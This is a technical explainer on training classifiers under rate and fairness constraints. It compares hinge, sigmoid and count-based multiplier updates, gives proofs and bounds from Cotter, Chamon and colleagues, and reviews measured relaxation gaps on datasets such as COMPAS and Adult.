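Filter A is the best filter that meets the limit, but it gives high scores to the messages it blocks, and the hinge counts each of those messages several times. The model player minimises the missed share plus λ times the hinge rate, so it chooses Filter C when λ is below 0.43 and Filter B when λ is above that, but never Filter A. Because C breaks the limit, the multiplier rises until training settles on B, which misses twice as many harmful messages as A. A sigmoid does not penalise high scores this way, but it is inaccurate for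 scores near the threshold.

Convergence is slow in the worst case. If each round finds a model within ρ of the best one for the current weights, then ε_θ is at most ρ, and ε_λ is at most 2G·√((m + 1)·ln(m + 1)/T) after T rounds, where G is the largest absolute value a constraint can take. For the 5% filter, G is 0.95, B is 1 and γ is about 0.05. Even if ρ is zero, bringing both error bounds down to one percentage point takes about 22 million rounds.

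Ordinary gradient steps on the model have a separate guarantee when the objective and the surrogates are convex, as they are for a linear classifier with hinge functions. The true constraints can be discontinuous, whereas earlier Lagrangian guarantees required them to be convex too. A sigmoid is not convex, so this guarantee does not apply to sigmoid surrogates.

### The proof, and where it needs an upper bound

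Write "avg" for the average over the T rounds. The weights change from round to round, so they stay inside the average. The equilibrium conditions are

avg L_θ(θₜ, λₜ) ≤ avg L_θ(θ*, λₜ) + ε_θ, for every model θ*

avg L_λ(θₜ, Mλₜ) ≤ avg L_λ(θₜ, λₜ) + ε_λ, for every replacement rule M

To bound the violations, let M move the objective's weight to constraint i and leave the other weights unchanged. The objective contributes nothing to L_λ, so this changes L_λ by λ₁·gᵢ(θₜ) in each round. The condition on the multiplier player then gives avg λ₁·gᵢ(θₜ) ≤ ε_λ. Because θ̄ weights each model by λ₁, dividing by λ̄₁ turns the left side into E[gᵢ(θ̄)]. This step does not use the surrogates, so it holds for any surrogate.

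To bound the objective, let M move all the weight to the objective instead. L_λ(θₜ, Mλₜ) is then zero, so

avg Σ λᵢ₊₁·gᵢ(θₜ) ≥ −ε_λ

The condition on the model player contains g̃ᵢ rather than gᵢ. The proof therefore needs g̃ᵢ ≥ gᵢ here, so that the same lower bound holds for the surrogates. Substituting it into that condition gives

avg λ₁·g₀(θₜ) ≤ λ̄₁·g₀(θ*) + Σ λ̄ᵢ₊₁·g̃ᵢ(θ*) + ε_θ + ε_λ

If θ* satisfies the surrogate constraints, the sum on the right is at most zero, and dividing by λ̄₁ gives the bound on the objective.

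Setting θ* = θ′ in the same inequality gives the bound on λ̄₁. The sum is then at most −(1 − λ̄₁)·γ, and the objective terms differ by at most λ̄₁·B. Hence (1 − λ̄₁)·γ ≤ λ̄₁·B + ε_θ + ε_λ, which rearranges to the bound. This bound also needs g̃ᵢ ≥ gᵢ. The guarantee on violations divides by λ̄₁, so it depends on the surrogate, but only through a number the developer can read after training.

### The extra error from a plain sigmoid

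A plain sigmoid can undercount, so g̃ᵢ ≥ gᵢ may fail. Let δ, which is at least zero, be the largest amount by which a relaxed constraint falls below the true one for any model in the training sequence. The lower bound for the surrogates then weakens from −ε_λ to −ε_λ − (1 − λ̄₁)·δ, and the results become

E[g₀(θ̄)] ≤ g₀(θ*) + [ε_θ + ε_λ + (1 − λ̄₁)·δ] / λ̄₁

λ̄₁ ≥ (γ − δ − ε_θ − ε_λ) / (γ − δ + B), if γ is greater than δ

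The bound on violations is still ε_λ/λ̄₁. The method can therefore still meet the true limit with a sigmoid, provided that some model satisfies the relaxed constraint by more than the sigmoid's largest undercount.

For the 5% filter, γ is at most 0.05. If its scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the earlier formulas limit δ to 0.028 at slope 10, which is small enough. At slope 1, they limit δ only to 0.28, so the theorem may guarantee nothing.

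The lender's 80% limit shows why the bound on the objective needs the extra term. The lender's objective is to keep the cut-off low. A cut-off of b = 0.112 satisfies the relaxed constraint but approves 88.8% of applicants, which breaks the true limit. The mixture that meets the true limit has an average cut-off of 0.2, which is worse by 0.088. The extra term allows for a difference of up to 0.18.

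### Reducing the mixture to m + 1 models

The equilibrium mixture can contain every model from training. The shrinking step, which picks the best probabilities for a set of saved models, works here too, with true counts in place of relaxed rates. Suppose training under the 5% limit saved three filters:

| | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter D | 30% | 2% |
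| Filter E | 18% | 4% |
| Filter F | 10% | 8% |

Using each filter a third of the time blocks 4.7% of harmless messages and misses 19.3% of harmful ones. The best mixture uses E with probability 75% and F with probability 25%, which blocks exactly 5% of harmless messages and misses 16% of harmful ones. It also misses fewer harmful messages than E alone, the best single filter within the limit.

The limit of m + 1 models follows from the linear program that chooses the probabilities p₁, ..., p_T for T saved models. This program has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, and in T dimensions a corner is a point where at least T of the conditions hold with equality. One of these is that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m are limits on the constraints. The remaining conditions, at least T − m − 1 of them, have the form pₜ = 0, so at most m + 1 models have positive probability.

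Cotter and colleagues suggest using bisection to find the smallest tolerance on the average constraints for which a solution exists. They also prove that the proxy-Lagrangian game has an exact equilibrium with at most m + 1 models. That proof assumes that the true constraints are continuous in the parameters, which counts are not, but the linear program does not require continuity.

The program often uses fewer models than the maximum allowed. In one experiment, the goal was to minimise the largest of a network's losses on four corrupted versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, which amounts to four constraints. The program put all the probability on one of 100 saved networks. That network's test error was between 1.62% and 1.67% on the four versions, compared with 1.96% to 2.15% for the uniform mixture.

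### A simpler version

A developer can skip the matrix, keep ordinary multipliers with a cap R on their sum, and replace the relaxed rate with the true rate in the usual multiplier update. Cotter and colleagues call this the external-regret version. They advise practitioners to use the surrogate for the model and the true count for the multipliers, though the caption of their pseudocode mistakenly swaps the two.

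They give no theoretical justification for this version, but a weaker guarantee follows from the same kind of argument. Let v be the largest average violation in the uniform mixture, and let ε_λ now stand for external regret. Comparing the actual multipliers with a choice that puts the whole budget R on that constraint gives R·v ≤ avg Σ λᵢ·gᵢ(θₜ) + ε_λ. If the surrogates never undercount, the sum is at most avg Σ λᵢ·g̃ᵢ(θₜ). The model player's condition limits that to B + ε_θ, as long as some model satisfies the surrogate constraints. Therefore

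v ≤ (B + ε_θ + ε_λ) / R

The mixture's objective is also within ε_θ + ε_λ of that of the best surrogate-feasible model. Making v small requires a large cap, which slows convergence. For the 5% filter, bringing both bounds down to one percentage point takes about 180 million rounds by this argument, compared with 22 million for the swap-regret version.

For developers who want a single model, Cotter and colleagues suggest keeping the "best iterate". They rank the saved models by loss and by largest constraint violation, score each model by the worse of its two ranks, and keep the model with the best score. This model has no guarantee, but it avoids the practical problems of a randomised classifier.

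### The 2018 experiments

The original experiments used hinges, not sigmoids, so they compare the true count with a surrogate that never undercounts. In the shorter paper, Cotter and colleagues trained a linear classifier on US census records from the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier had to identify high earners in each of four groups at no less than 95% of the overall rate for high earners. The table gives test results, with each group's rate as a percentage of that overall rate. Both constrained methods use the mixture after shrinking, which had three models.

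| | Error | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Hinge for the model, count for the multipliers | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

When both players used the hinge, the classifier exceeded the requirement and its error rose by 1.3 points. Using the true count to set the multipliers removed that increase. The ratios for women and Black people were then exactly 95.0% on the training data, but slightly below the target on the test data. The hinge was stricter than necessary, which had left a margin for such changes between datasets.

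The longer paper covers seven datasets, four of them from Google. Its results for six of the seven are below, again after shrinking, with swap regret for the version that uses counts. The violation is the largest across all constraints, in percentage points, and a negative value means every constraint was satisfied with slack.

| Dataset | Hinge for both: training error | Test error | Test violation | Count for multipliers: training error | Test error | Test violation |
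|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 9.6% | 9.5% | −0.3 | 9.4% | 9.5% | 0.2 |
| Adult | 14.3% | 14.4% | 0.3 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 5.6 |
| COMPAS | 37.1% | 36.8% | 2.8 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 1.1 |
| Business Entity | 24.1% | 25.4% | 2.8 | 17.5% | 19.8% | 9.0 |
| Map Intent | 31.3% | 31.2% | 3.1 | 29.5% | 30.0% | 1.8 |
| Filtering | 33.6% | 33.7% | −0.1 | 32.3% | 32.4% | 1.3 |

The Business Entity task is to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same business. It has 19 constraints, including at least 95% recall in each of 16 countries. The hinge and the count-based mixture both satisfied every constraint on the training data, but the hinge's error was 6.5 points higher. On the test data, the mixture kept most of this advantage but violated the constraints by up to 9.0 points, compared with 2.8 for the hinge. Cotter and colleagues point out that some countries had very few examples.

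In Map Intent, a model decides whether a search query calls for a map, and it must be at least as accurate as the existing model in each of ten regions. On the training data, the hinge reduced the largest violation only from 1.9 points, with no constraints, to 1.8. Setting the multipliers from the true counts eliminated the violation and also lowered the error. Because the hinge never undercounts, the hinge run must have violated the hinge version of the constraints as well.

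The Adult results differ from those in the shorter paper. The hinge reduced accuracy very little, and the count-based mixture violated the constraints on test data by 5.6 points, no better than a model trained without constraints. Cotter and colleagues attribute the violation to a group with only 345 positive training examples.

They say that the question of which approach gives better solutions in practice "remains inconclusive", because on most datasets one method had the lower test error and the other the smaller test violation. Yet in their conclusions they call the benefit of using unrelaxed counts for the multipliers their clearest experimental finding, and they advise against relaxing the constraints for both players. The training results support this stronger claim. The count-based mixture had a lower training error than the hinge on six of the seven datasets. On Adult, the two errors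 were the same, and the mixture also had a violation of 1.8 points.

They found little reason to prefer swap regret. The external-regret version usually had slightly smaller test violations and slightly higher test errors. The exception was Map Intent, where swap regret was better on both, with a test error of 30.0% against 31.0%. On COMPAS, the best iterate of the external-regret version, a single model without randomisation, satisfied every constraint on the test data with an error of 31.0%, about the same as without constraints.

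### Use since then

Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) present *Cooper*, a PyTorch library for constrained training that supports this split of roles. They describe Google's earlier library for the same purpose, TFCO, as no longer actively maintained. For a given constraint, a Cooper user can supply a differentiable `violation`, which provides the model's gradient, and a `strict_violation`, which updates the multiplier. If the user supplies only the first, Cooper uses it for both.

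Cooper updates the multipliers by ordinary gradient ascent, so in practice it uses the external-regret version. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls gradient descent on the model with gradient ascent on the multipliers the standard scheme in constrained deep learning. The swap-regret matrix would also be unwieldy with many constraints. For m constraints it has (m + 1)² entries, or about 100 million when m is 10,000. When even one multiplier per constraint is too many, a neural network can generate the multipliers, but the same paper warns that a network that is too small enforces averages of the constraints rather than each one.

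The same split works for counts outside classification. *L0onie* (Ramirez and Gallego-Posada, 2022) compresses an image by training a network to reproduce it and storing the network's parameters. The constraint limits the stored size, which depends on how many parameters are nonzero. Each parameter has a gate, a sigmoid stretched to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipped between 0 and 1 so that it can close completely. A closed gate has no gradient, so the model update uses a smooth function, the expected size when the gates open and close at random. The multiplier update uses the network's actual size after rounding. On 24 test photographs, the method gave slightly better image quality than COIN, an earlier method that trains a smaller network with no gates.

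The most direct test with a sigmoid is in Cooper's tutorial *Linear classification with rate constraints*. It trains a linear classifier on 400 points, half blue and half red, from four clusters, and requires the classifier to label at least 70% of the points blue. The surrogate is the average predicted probability of blue, which is a sigmoid rate with slope 1.

| Training | Share labelled blue |
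|---|---|
| No constraint | 50% |
| Sigmoid for both players | 66% |
| Sigmoid for the model, count for the multiplier | 70% |

These figures come from a single run and describe only the training data, but the method did what the theory predicts. Ramirez and colleagues set their 70% target on the average predicted probability, using data of the same design, so the share of data points their classifiers assigned to the class may have been a few percentage points lower.

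## Guarantees that depend on scores staying away from the threshold

Setting the multipliers from the true count keeps a mixture of models within the original limit, but the guarantee on its objective holds only relative to models that satisfy the surrogate constraint. Chamon and colleagues also use a sigmoid in the model update and indicators in the multiplier update. Their guarantee is stronger because it holds relative to the best model that satisfies the original constraint, but it requires scores to stay away from the threshold. Their theory also covers new data. Examples and derivations without a named source are direct calculations.

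### Near-PACC learnability

PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is a standard account of when a model trained on a sample will do well on new data. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) adds constraints to it, and a second C to the name. A class of models, such as all networks with a given architecture, is near-PACC learnable if some training procedure works for any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ. Given enough data, the procedure must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model that

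- exceeds each limit by at most ε on new data, and
- has an objective within ε₀ + ε of the best model that satisfies the constraints.

More data reduces ε but not the fixed error ε₀. Because ε₀ affects only the objective, a filter from a poor class of models may miss more harmful messages than necessary but still meets the limit on harmless ones. If ε₀ is zero, the class is PACC learnable.

"Enough data" can mean a lot of data. One bound that Chamon and colleagues use depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. For a linear filter with 20 inputs, it is 21. With 10,000 harmless messages and δ = 0.05, the bound allows the true rate on new messages to be, in the worst case, 14.6 percentage points above the rate in training. With a million messages, this gap falls to 1.8 points.

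### Why flexible models have a small fixed error

The fixed error comes from the duality gap, which is the difference between the best objective a single model can reach under the constraints and the value of the Lagrangian game. For the lender's relaxed 80% limit at slope 5, the best single cut-off is 0.112, but the mixture of two cut-offs averages 0.083.

Chamon and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model has no such gap, because it can match a mixture without randomising. If a mixture uses model A three-quarters of the time and model B otherwise, a flexible model can divide the inputs into two regions and use A's predictions in one and B's in the other. When no single input has positive probability, a theorem by Lyapunov guarantees that some division reproduces the mixture's objective and all its constraint values exactly.

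A real network can only approximate such a function. If its average approximation error is ν, then ε₀ is proportional to M·ν, where M is the fastest rate at which the objective or a constraint can change with the model's output. Functions with a finite M are called Lipschitz. A sigmoid of slope a changes at a rate of up to a/4, which is 2 at slope 8 and 25 at slope 100, so a steeper sigmoid weakens the bound. This result does not cover a count, which has no finite M because it jumps.

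### Two bounds that hold for counts

As before, gᵢ is a true constraint value, and each round finds a model whose Lagrangian value is within ρ of the minimum. The usual multiplier update raises λᵢ by at least η·gᵢ, so if λᵢ starts at zero and ends at λᵢ(T) after T rounds,

average of gᵢ(θₜ) ≤ λᵢ(T) / (η·T)

This holds for any sequence of models, however training produced them. If η is 0.01 and the multiplier is 5 after 100,000 rounds, the average violation on the training data is at most 0.5 percentage points. As in the earlier equilibrium theorem, the multipliers stay bounded if some model satisfies the constraints with a margin, so the average violation shrinks as training continues. For new data, Chamon and colleagues add the sampling error to the bound. The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from the training sequence.

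Their bound on the objective assumes Lipschitz functions, but the part of the proof that concerns the training data does not need this. With m constraints whose values lie between −1 and 1, the multiplier updates imply that the average of Σ λᵢ·gᵢ is at least −η·m/2. Each model's Lagrangian value is also at most ρ above that of any other model θ*. If θ* satisfies the true constraints, its Lagrangian value is at most g₀(θ*), and therefore

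average of g₀(θₜ) ≤ g₀(θ*) + ρ + η·m/2

This guarantee compares the trained model with every model that the original constraint allows. The difficult term is ρ, because gradient descent minimises the Lagrangian with sigmoids instead of the one with counts.

### Proposition V.1

Chamon and colleagues bound the error from this substitution. Let L be the Lagrangian with counts and L̃ the one with sigmoids, and let θ_R and θ_σ be their minimisers for the same multipliers. If every score has a margin of at least τ, then

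L(θ_σ) ≤ L(θ_R) + 2·‖λ‖·(1 − σ(a·τ))

where ‖λ‖ is the sum of the multipliers. To prove this, note that L̃(θ_R) − L̃(θ_σ) cannot be negative, because θ_σ minimises L̃. Adding it to the difference in L gives

L(θ_σ) − L(θ_R) ≤ [L(θ_σ) − L̃(θ_σ)] + [L̃(θ_R) − L(θ_R)]

The objective cancels inside each bracket, leaving the multipliers times the relaxation gaps. When the margin is at least τ, a sigmoid differs from its indicator by at most 1 − σ(a·τ), so each bracket is at most ‖λ‖·(1 − σ(a·τ)).

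The two brackets concern different models, so the proof needs the margin to hold at both minimisers and for every training example. The published condition is weaker because it requires only the larger of two margins to reach τ. The sigmoid minimiser also appears twice in that condition, where one entry was presumably meant to be θ_R. The proposition can fail under the published condition, for example in a choice among three filters at slope 1.

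| | Harmful messages missed | Scores of harmless messages | True rate | Sigmoid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter G | 0% | 40% at +5, 60% at −5 | 40% | 40.1% |
| Filter H | 10% | All just below 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Filter J | 30% | All at −5 | 0% | 0.7% |

With a multiplier of 1, Filter J has the lowest sum of missed share and sigmoid rate, at 0.307. When the true rate replaces the sigmoid rate, Filter H has the lowest sum, at 0.10, and Filter J has 0.30. Training therefore picks a filter that is 0.20 worse than the best one, although the proposition with τ = 5 bounds this gap at 0.013. The published condition holds here at every multiplier, because Filter H never minimises the sigmoid version and the other two filters have wide margins. The correct condition requires the smaller of the two margins to be at least τ.

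### How wide the margin must be

At the slope of 8 that Chamon and colleagues use, the bound is as follows.

| Margin τ | 1 − σ(8τ) | Bound on ρ per unit of multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.036 |

If the objective is a share between 0 and 1, an error bound of 0.62 rules out very few values, and with a multiplier of 2 it rules out none. The margin can be at most 0.5 here, because the sigmoid acts on a probability minus 0.5.

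The error also grows with the multipliers, so the proof that they stay bounded now works only if some model satisfies the constraints with more than 2·(1 − σ(a·τ)) to spare. The 5% filter has at most 0.05 to spare, so a·τ must exceed 3.7. At slope 8, the margin τ must exceed 0.46.

Such margins are implausible when the constraint affects the outcome. The condition must hold at every multiplier, and a binding constraint has to change some decisions as the multiplier rises from zero. If the model changes continuously with the multiplier, each input whose decision changes has a score of exactly 0 at some multiplier, so the condition can hold only if the model jumps from one set of decisions to another.

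Penalising counts can also move scores to the threshold. Suppose raising a harmless message's score from 0 to 1 would reduce the training loss, but by less than the penalty the multiplier adds for blocking the message. If the model can set this score freely, the minimiser of the true Lagrangian puts it at exactly 0, where the message still counts as unblocked.

A large dataset makes the condition harder to meet, because the input closest to the threshold determines τ. If 10,000 applicants have evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1, any cut-off the lender chooses in that range is within 0.00005 of some applicant's score. Even at slope 50, the bound is then 0.999 per unit of multiplier, almost the same as if every applicant were at the threshold. But the same proof works with any limit on the relaxation gap, and the density-based limit from earlier gives a bound of about 0.028 per unit of multiplier.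 For large datasets, a limit on how many scores lie near the threshold is therefore a more useful assumption than a margin for every score.

### The COMPAS experiment

Chamon and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS data with a logistic classifier and applied the 1-point allowance described earlier to each racial group. In the dataset, 45.5% of all defendants and 52.3% of African-Americans reoffended. Without constraints, the classifier was right on 68.5% of the test cases. It predicted reoffending for 38.4% of defendants overall and 52.2% of African-Americans, a difference of 13.8 points.

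With the constraint, the overall rate was 38.9% and the excess for African-Americans fell to 1.5 points, with almost no change in accuracy. The predicted rate for white defendants rose from 24.1% to 39.8%, close to the 39.1% who actually reoffended. The classifier could use race as an input, and being African-American raised the predicted odds of reoffending by almost 30% before the constraint was added and lowered them by 40% afterward. False negatives, which had been concentrated among white defendants, became more common among African-Americans.

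The remaining excess over the allowance is half a point. This may not be a relaxation gap, because the multipliers respond to counts and the rates are measured on test data. In a group of 600 people, a rate near 40% has a standard error of 2 points.

The margin condition cannot explain the good result, which is much better than the method's guarantee on the objective would suggest. If the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, an accuracy of 68.5% means they are 0.185 from one half on average. The smallest margin cannot exceed this average, so Proposition V.1 allows an error of at least 0.37 per unit of multiplier.

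### Whether a single model is enough

The bounds on counts apply to a random draw from many models, but most developers want to deploy a single model. Chamon and colleagues also state that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian is feasible at the optimal multipliers. This may not help much. At the lender's balancing multiplier of 1.32, the minimisers are b = 0, which breaks the relaxed 80% limit, and b = 0.748, which satisfies it but approves only a quarter of applicants.

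With several constraints, there may be no feasible minimiser, as in the earlier problem where every corner of the rectangle violated a constraint. The proof by Chamon and colleagues misses such cases because it sets negative constraint values to zero before averaging, which prevents one model's slack from offsetting another's violation. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) notes more generally that the optimal multipliers determine only an average of constraint values, so the feasibility of one model needs a separate proof. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which studies constraints at individual inputs, proves its bounds for at least one minimiser but not for all.

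*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) gives conditions under which every minimiser is nearly feasible. The objective and constraints must be convex in the model's outputs and Lipschitz, with Lipschitz gradients. The objective must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. An ideal, fully flexible model then has a single minimiser, which rules out ties like the lender's. Under some further regularity conditions, a network that can approximate any such model to within ν has constraint values that differ from the ideal ones by at most a multiple of √ν.

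Rate constraints do not meet these conditions, whether they use a count, which jumps, or a sigmoid, which curves downwards above the threshold. Elenter and colleagues' COMPAS experiment instead used a smooth constraint, which limited how much the predicted probabilities could change when a defendant's recorded race or gender changed. Even so, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of the training iterations they plotted. The last model was still about as accurate and fair as one drawn at random from the training sequence, and increasing the network's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

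*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) proves that the individual models produced by the augmented Lagrangian method approach feasibility as training continues, without averaging. The result doesn't require convexity, but each round must come close enough to the global minimum. The paper also proves PACC learnability with no fixed error. The basic theory requires continuous functions, and the proof that finite optimal multipliers exist requires them to be twice differentiable. A sigmoid constraint on a smooth network meets both requirements, but the guarantee then covers only the relaxed constraint.

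Boero and colleagues used the same kind of smooth constraint on COMPAS. Changing the recorded gender altered 7.6% of the last model's predictions after ordinary Lagrangian training and 1.5% after augmented Lagrangian training. A model drawn at random from the ordinary training sequence did about as well as the last model from augmented training.

### Requiring exactly equal rates

Some fairness rules require two rates to be exactly equal. The usual theory for inequalities aims for a slightly stricter limit, so that the network still meets the real one despite its approximation error. An equality can't be tightened this way, so Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, need an extra term in their bound for how far the parameters must move to turn a near-equality into an exact one. They assume that the objective and constraints are Lipschitz in the model's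 outputs, and that the outputs are Lipschitz in the parameters. Their theorem bounds the error in the optimal value but does not establish whether the final model is feasible.

These assumptions can hold for a sigmoid but not for a count. On a finite dataset, exact equality between rates computed from counts may not be a sensible goal. If one group has 300 people and the other 701, the two approval rates can be equal only when the lender approves everyone or no one, because 701 is prime. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that each small deviation from equality be achievable by some model, on the training data as well as in the population.

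In their COMPAS experiment, Barthakur and Chamon replaced the indicators with sigmoids to train by gradient descent. Over ten random splits of the data, the equality constraint produced differences between groups about as small as those from a two-sided limit with a tolerance of 0.0001. A tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably larger differences. They also set the same target rate for every group. A target of 50% gave the same test accuracy as only requiring equal rates, but targets of 10% and 90% produced classifiers that made nearly the same prediction for everyone.

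## Measured gaps in fairness-constrained training

Most published measurements of the relaxation gap come from fairness research, and most of those concern demographic parity between two groups. Demographic parity limits the difference between two rates, and the factor-of-two guarantee does not help with differences. Limiting a difference also makes convex training difficult. Suppose a developer replaces the indicator with a function φ and limits the difference between the groups' averages of φ in either direction. This limit is convex in the scores only if φ is both convex and concave, so φ must be a straight line. Several early methods therefore used a straight line, a much cruder replacement than a sigmoid. Numbers below without a named source come from direct calculation.

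### Three reasons for missing a target

A study that trains a classifier to a limit and then counts its decisions on test data measures the sum of three quantities:

true difference on test data = relaxed difference in training
+ (true − relaxed difference in training)
+ (true difference on test data − true difference in training)

If the relaxed difference in training exceeds the limit, the optimisation has failed. The gap between the true and relaxed differences in training is the effect of the relaxation. Any change in the true difference from training to test data is sampling error, which includes overfitting. Suppose the limit is 1 point and the relaxed difference in training is also 1 point, but the true difference is 6 points in training and 8 on test data. The relaxation then accounts for 5 of the 7 excess points and sampling error for the other 2. Several of the studies below report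 only the true difference on test data, so separating the causes requires other evidence.

### The covariance proxy

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted classifiers that satisfy the 80% rule or a stricter ratio. Instead of limiting the ratio, they limited the covariance between group membership and the score:

|(1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · sᵢ| ≤ c

Here zᵢ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and sᵢ is the score. The covariance equals N_A·N_B/N² times the difference between the two groups' average scores. The constraint is therefore demographic parity with the score in place of each indicator.

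They trained logistic regression and support vector machines on the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute, and on the Bank Marketing data, with age as the protected attribute. The Bank Marketing task is to predict which clients will open a term deposit. On the training data, the rates became more equal as the covariance fell, and were equal when it reached zero. The training problem is convex, so poor optimisation is unlikely to explain any mismatch, and sampling error plays no part on the training data. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the relaxation, which worked well for these classifiers.

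Zafar and colleagues describe this relationship as "only empirically observed" and say it depends on the classifier and the dataset. Their claim that equal rates imply a covariance near zero on a large enough dataset is false. Suppose half of each group scores −1, while the other half scores +1 in group A and +9 in group B. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, but their average scores are 0 and 4, so the covariance is not zero.

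### Zero covariance with unequal rates

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that a classifier can also satisfy the proxy perfectly and still be very unfair. One reason is the intercept, the constant term in the score. Adding b to every score adds b·(1/N)·Σ(zᵢ − z̄) to the covariance, and this sum is always zero, so the intercept changes both approval rates without affecting the proxy.

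For example, suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of −1, but the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The covariance is zero in every row of this table:

| Added to every score | Group A approved | Group B approved | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | +15.0 points |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 69.1% | −15.0 points |

A sigmoid does respond to the difference in spread. In the first row, the relaxed difference is about 5 points at slope 1 and 14.5 points at slope 8.

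Flexible classifiers make the proxy even less reliable. Lohaus and colleagues trained kernel classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of similarities to known examples, on 1,000 people from the Adult data. With little regularisation, tightening the covariance limit had no effect on the true difference. A flexible model can meet the limit by changing a few scores by a large amount. For example, in a group of 1,000 people, raising one approved person's score from 1 to 101 raises the group's average by 0.1 but changes no decision.

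They also examined a 2019 method by Wu and colleagues, which keeps training convex by using one surrogate above the indicator and another below it. On a small artificial dataset, no classifier could satisfy both constraints for any allowed difference up to about 1.13. Two rates can differ by at most 1, so the method had no solution there for any meaningful limit.

SearchFair, the method of Lohaus and colleagues, minimises the loss plus λ times a convex surrogate for the signed difference between the two groups' rates. At λ = 0 one group has the higher rate, and at a large λ the other usually does. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the true difference changes continuously with λ, so some value in between gives exact parity. SearchFair finds this value by repeatedly halving the interval, using true counts to set the weight on the surrogate, as the method of Cotter and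 colleagues does. The proof requires a strongly convex training problem, which excludes deep networks.

Lohaus and colleagues compared these methods on six datasets, with ten repeats and an allowed difference of zero. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) reprints the scores for four of the datasets next to results for its own surrogate, which is based on the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). Each cell below gives the difference between the groups' rates on test data in percentage points, with the error rate in brackets.

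| Dataset | No constraint | Covariance proxy | SearchFair | Cotter and colleagues | Tanh surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 19 (17%) | 20 (18%) | 0 (24%) | 0 (24%) | 9 (18%) |
| COMPAS | 20 (32%) | 3 (42%) | 3 (45%) | 4 (40%) | 4 (32%) |
| Dutch census | 16 (18%) | 3 (23%) | 2 (23%) | 1 (25%) | 8 (19%) |
| CelebA | 20 (15%) | 17 (15%) | 1 (17%) | 1 (18%) | 6 (16%) |

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to predict whether the person is smiling, and the groups are men and women. The covariance proxy left 17 points of the 20-point gap between the groups. Poor optimisation is an unlikely cause, because training with the proxy is a convex problem. Sampling error cannot explain much of the gap either, because SearchFair chose its weight using the training data and was within about 1 point of parity on the test data. Nearly all of the 17 points must therefore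 come from the relaxation.

On Adult, the proxy had no benefit. The table does not list the kernel used for this score, but it was probably the more flexible one, since Lohaus and colleagues found that a linear kernel gave reasonable results on this dataset. SearchFair's result is less informative about sampling error here because its 24% error is the same as that of a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, and such a classifier has equal rates on any sample.

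The proxy's success also depended on which rates it had to equalise. On COMPAS it reduced the difference in overall rates from 20 points to 3. Under equality of opportunity, which compares the rates only among people whose true label is positive, it reduced the difference from 23 points to 21.

### The hyperbolic tangent

Padh and colleagues replace the indicator with

tanh(c · max(0, s))

and set c to 3. Since tanh(u) = 2·σ(2u) − 1, this is a doubled sigmoid of slope 6, lowered by 1 and cut off at zero. It is exact for scores below the threshold and too low for scores above it. In the first row of the normal example, it undercounts group A's rate by about 4.5 points and group B's by about 3.8. Most of the error cancels, which leaves a relaxed difference of 15.7 points. The function is flat below the threshold, so the fairness term has no gradient at the scores of people the model refuses.

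Padh and colleagues say their function approximates fairness "provably better" than earlier ones, but their theorem only shows that it approaches the indicator as c goes to infinity. A sigmoid also approaches the indicator as it steepens, except at the threshold itself.

In experiments by Padh and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers cut the difference on COMPAS from 20 points to 4 without increasing the error. A difference of 9 points remained on Adult and 8 on the Dutch census data. We cannot separate the three causes from these results, because Padh and colleagues set no target. Their algorithm produces models with different trade-offs, and they choose the one closest to an ideal combination of accuracy and fairness on validation data. The 9 points on Adult could simply reflect the trade-off that this rule selected. The comparison also mixes the effect of the surrogate with that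 of the model, since the other columns mostly describe kernel classifiers.

### Penalties that grow without limit

A linear surrogate can also make training fail. *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (Bendekgey and Sudderth, 2021) studies training that minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the relaxed difference, with λ raised until the true difference is within the tolerance. The relaxation gap therefore cannot directly cause a missed target on the training data, and the comparison shows whether each surrogate can reach the target and how much accuracy is lost in doing so.

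In one artificial dataset, an unconstrained classifier was 89% accurate, with a difference of 33 points between the groups. Reducing the difference to 3 points lowered accuracy to 74%, whether the surrogate was a straight line or a smoother function. Adding a single extreme example, which the unconstrained classifier already got right, lowered accuracy with the straight line to 53% at the same 3-point difference. The result with the smoother surrogate did not change.

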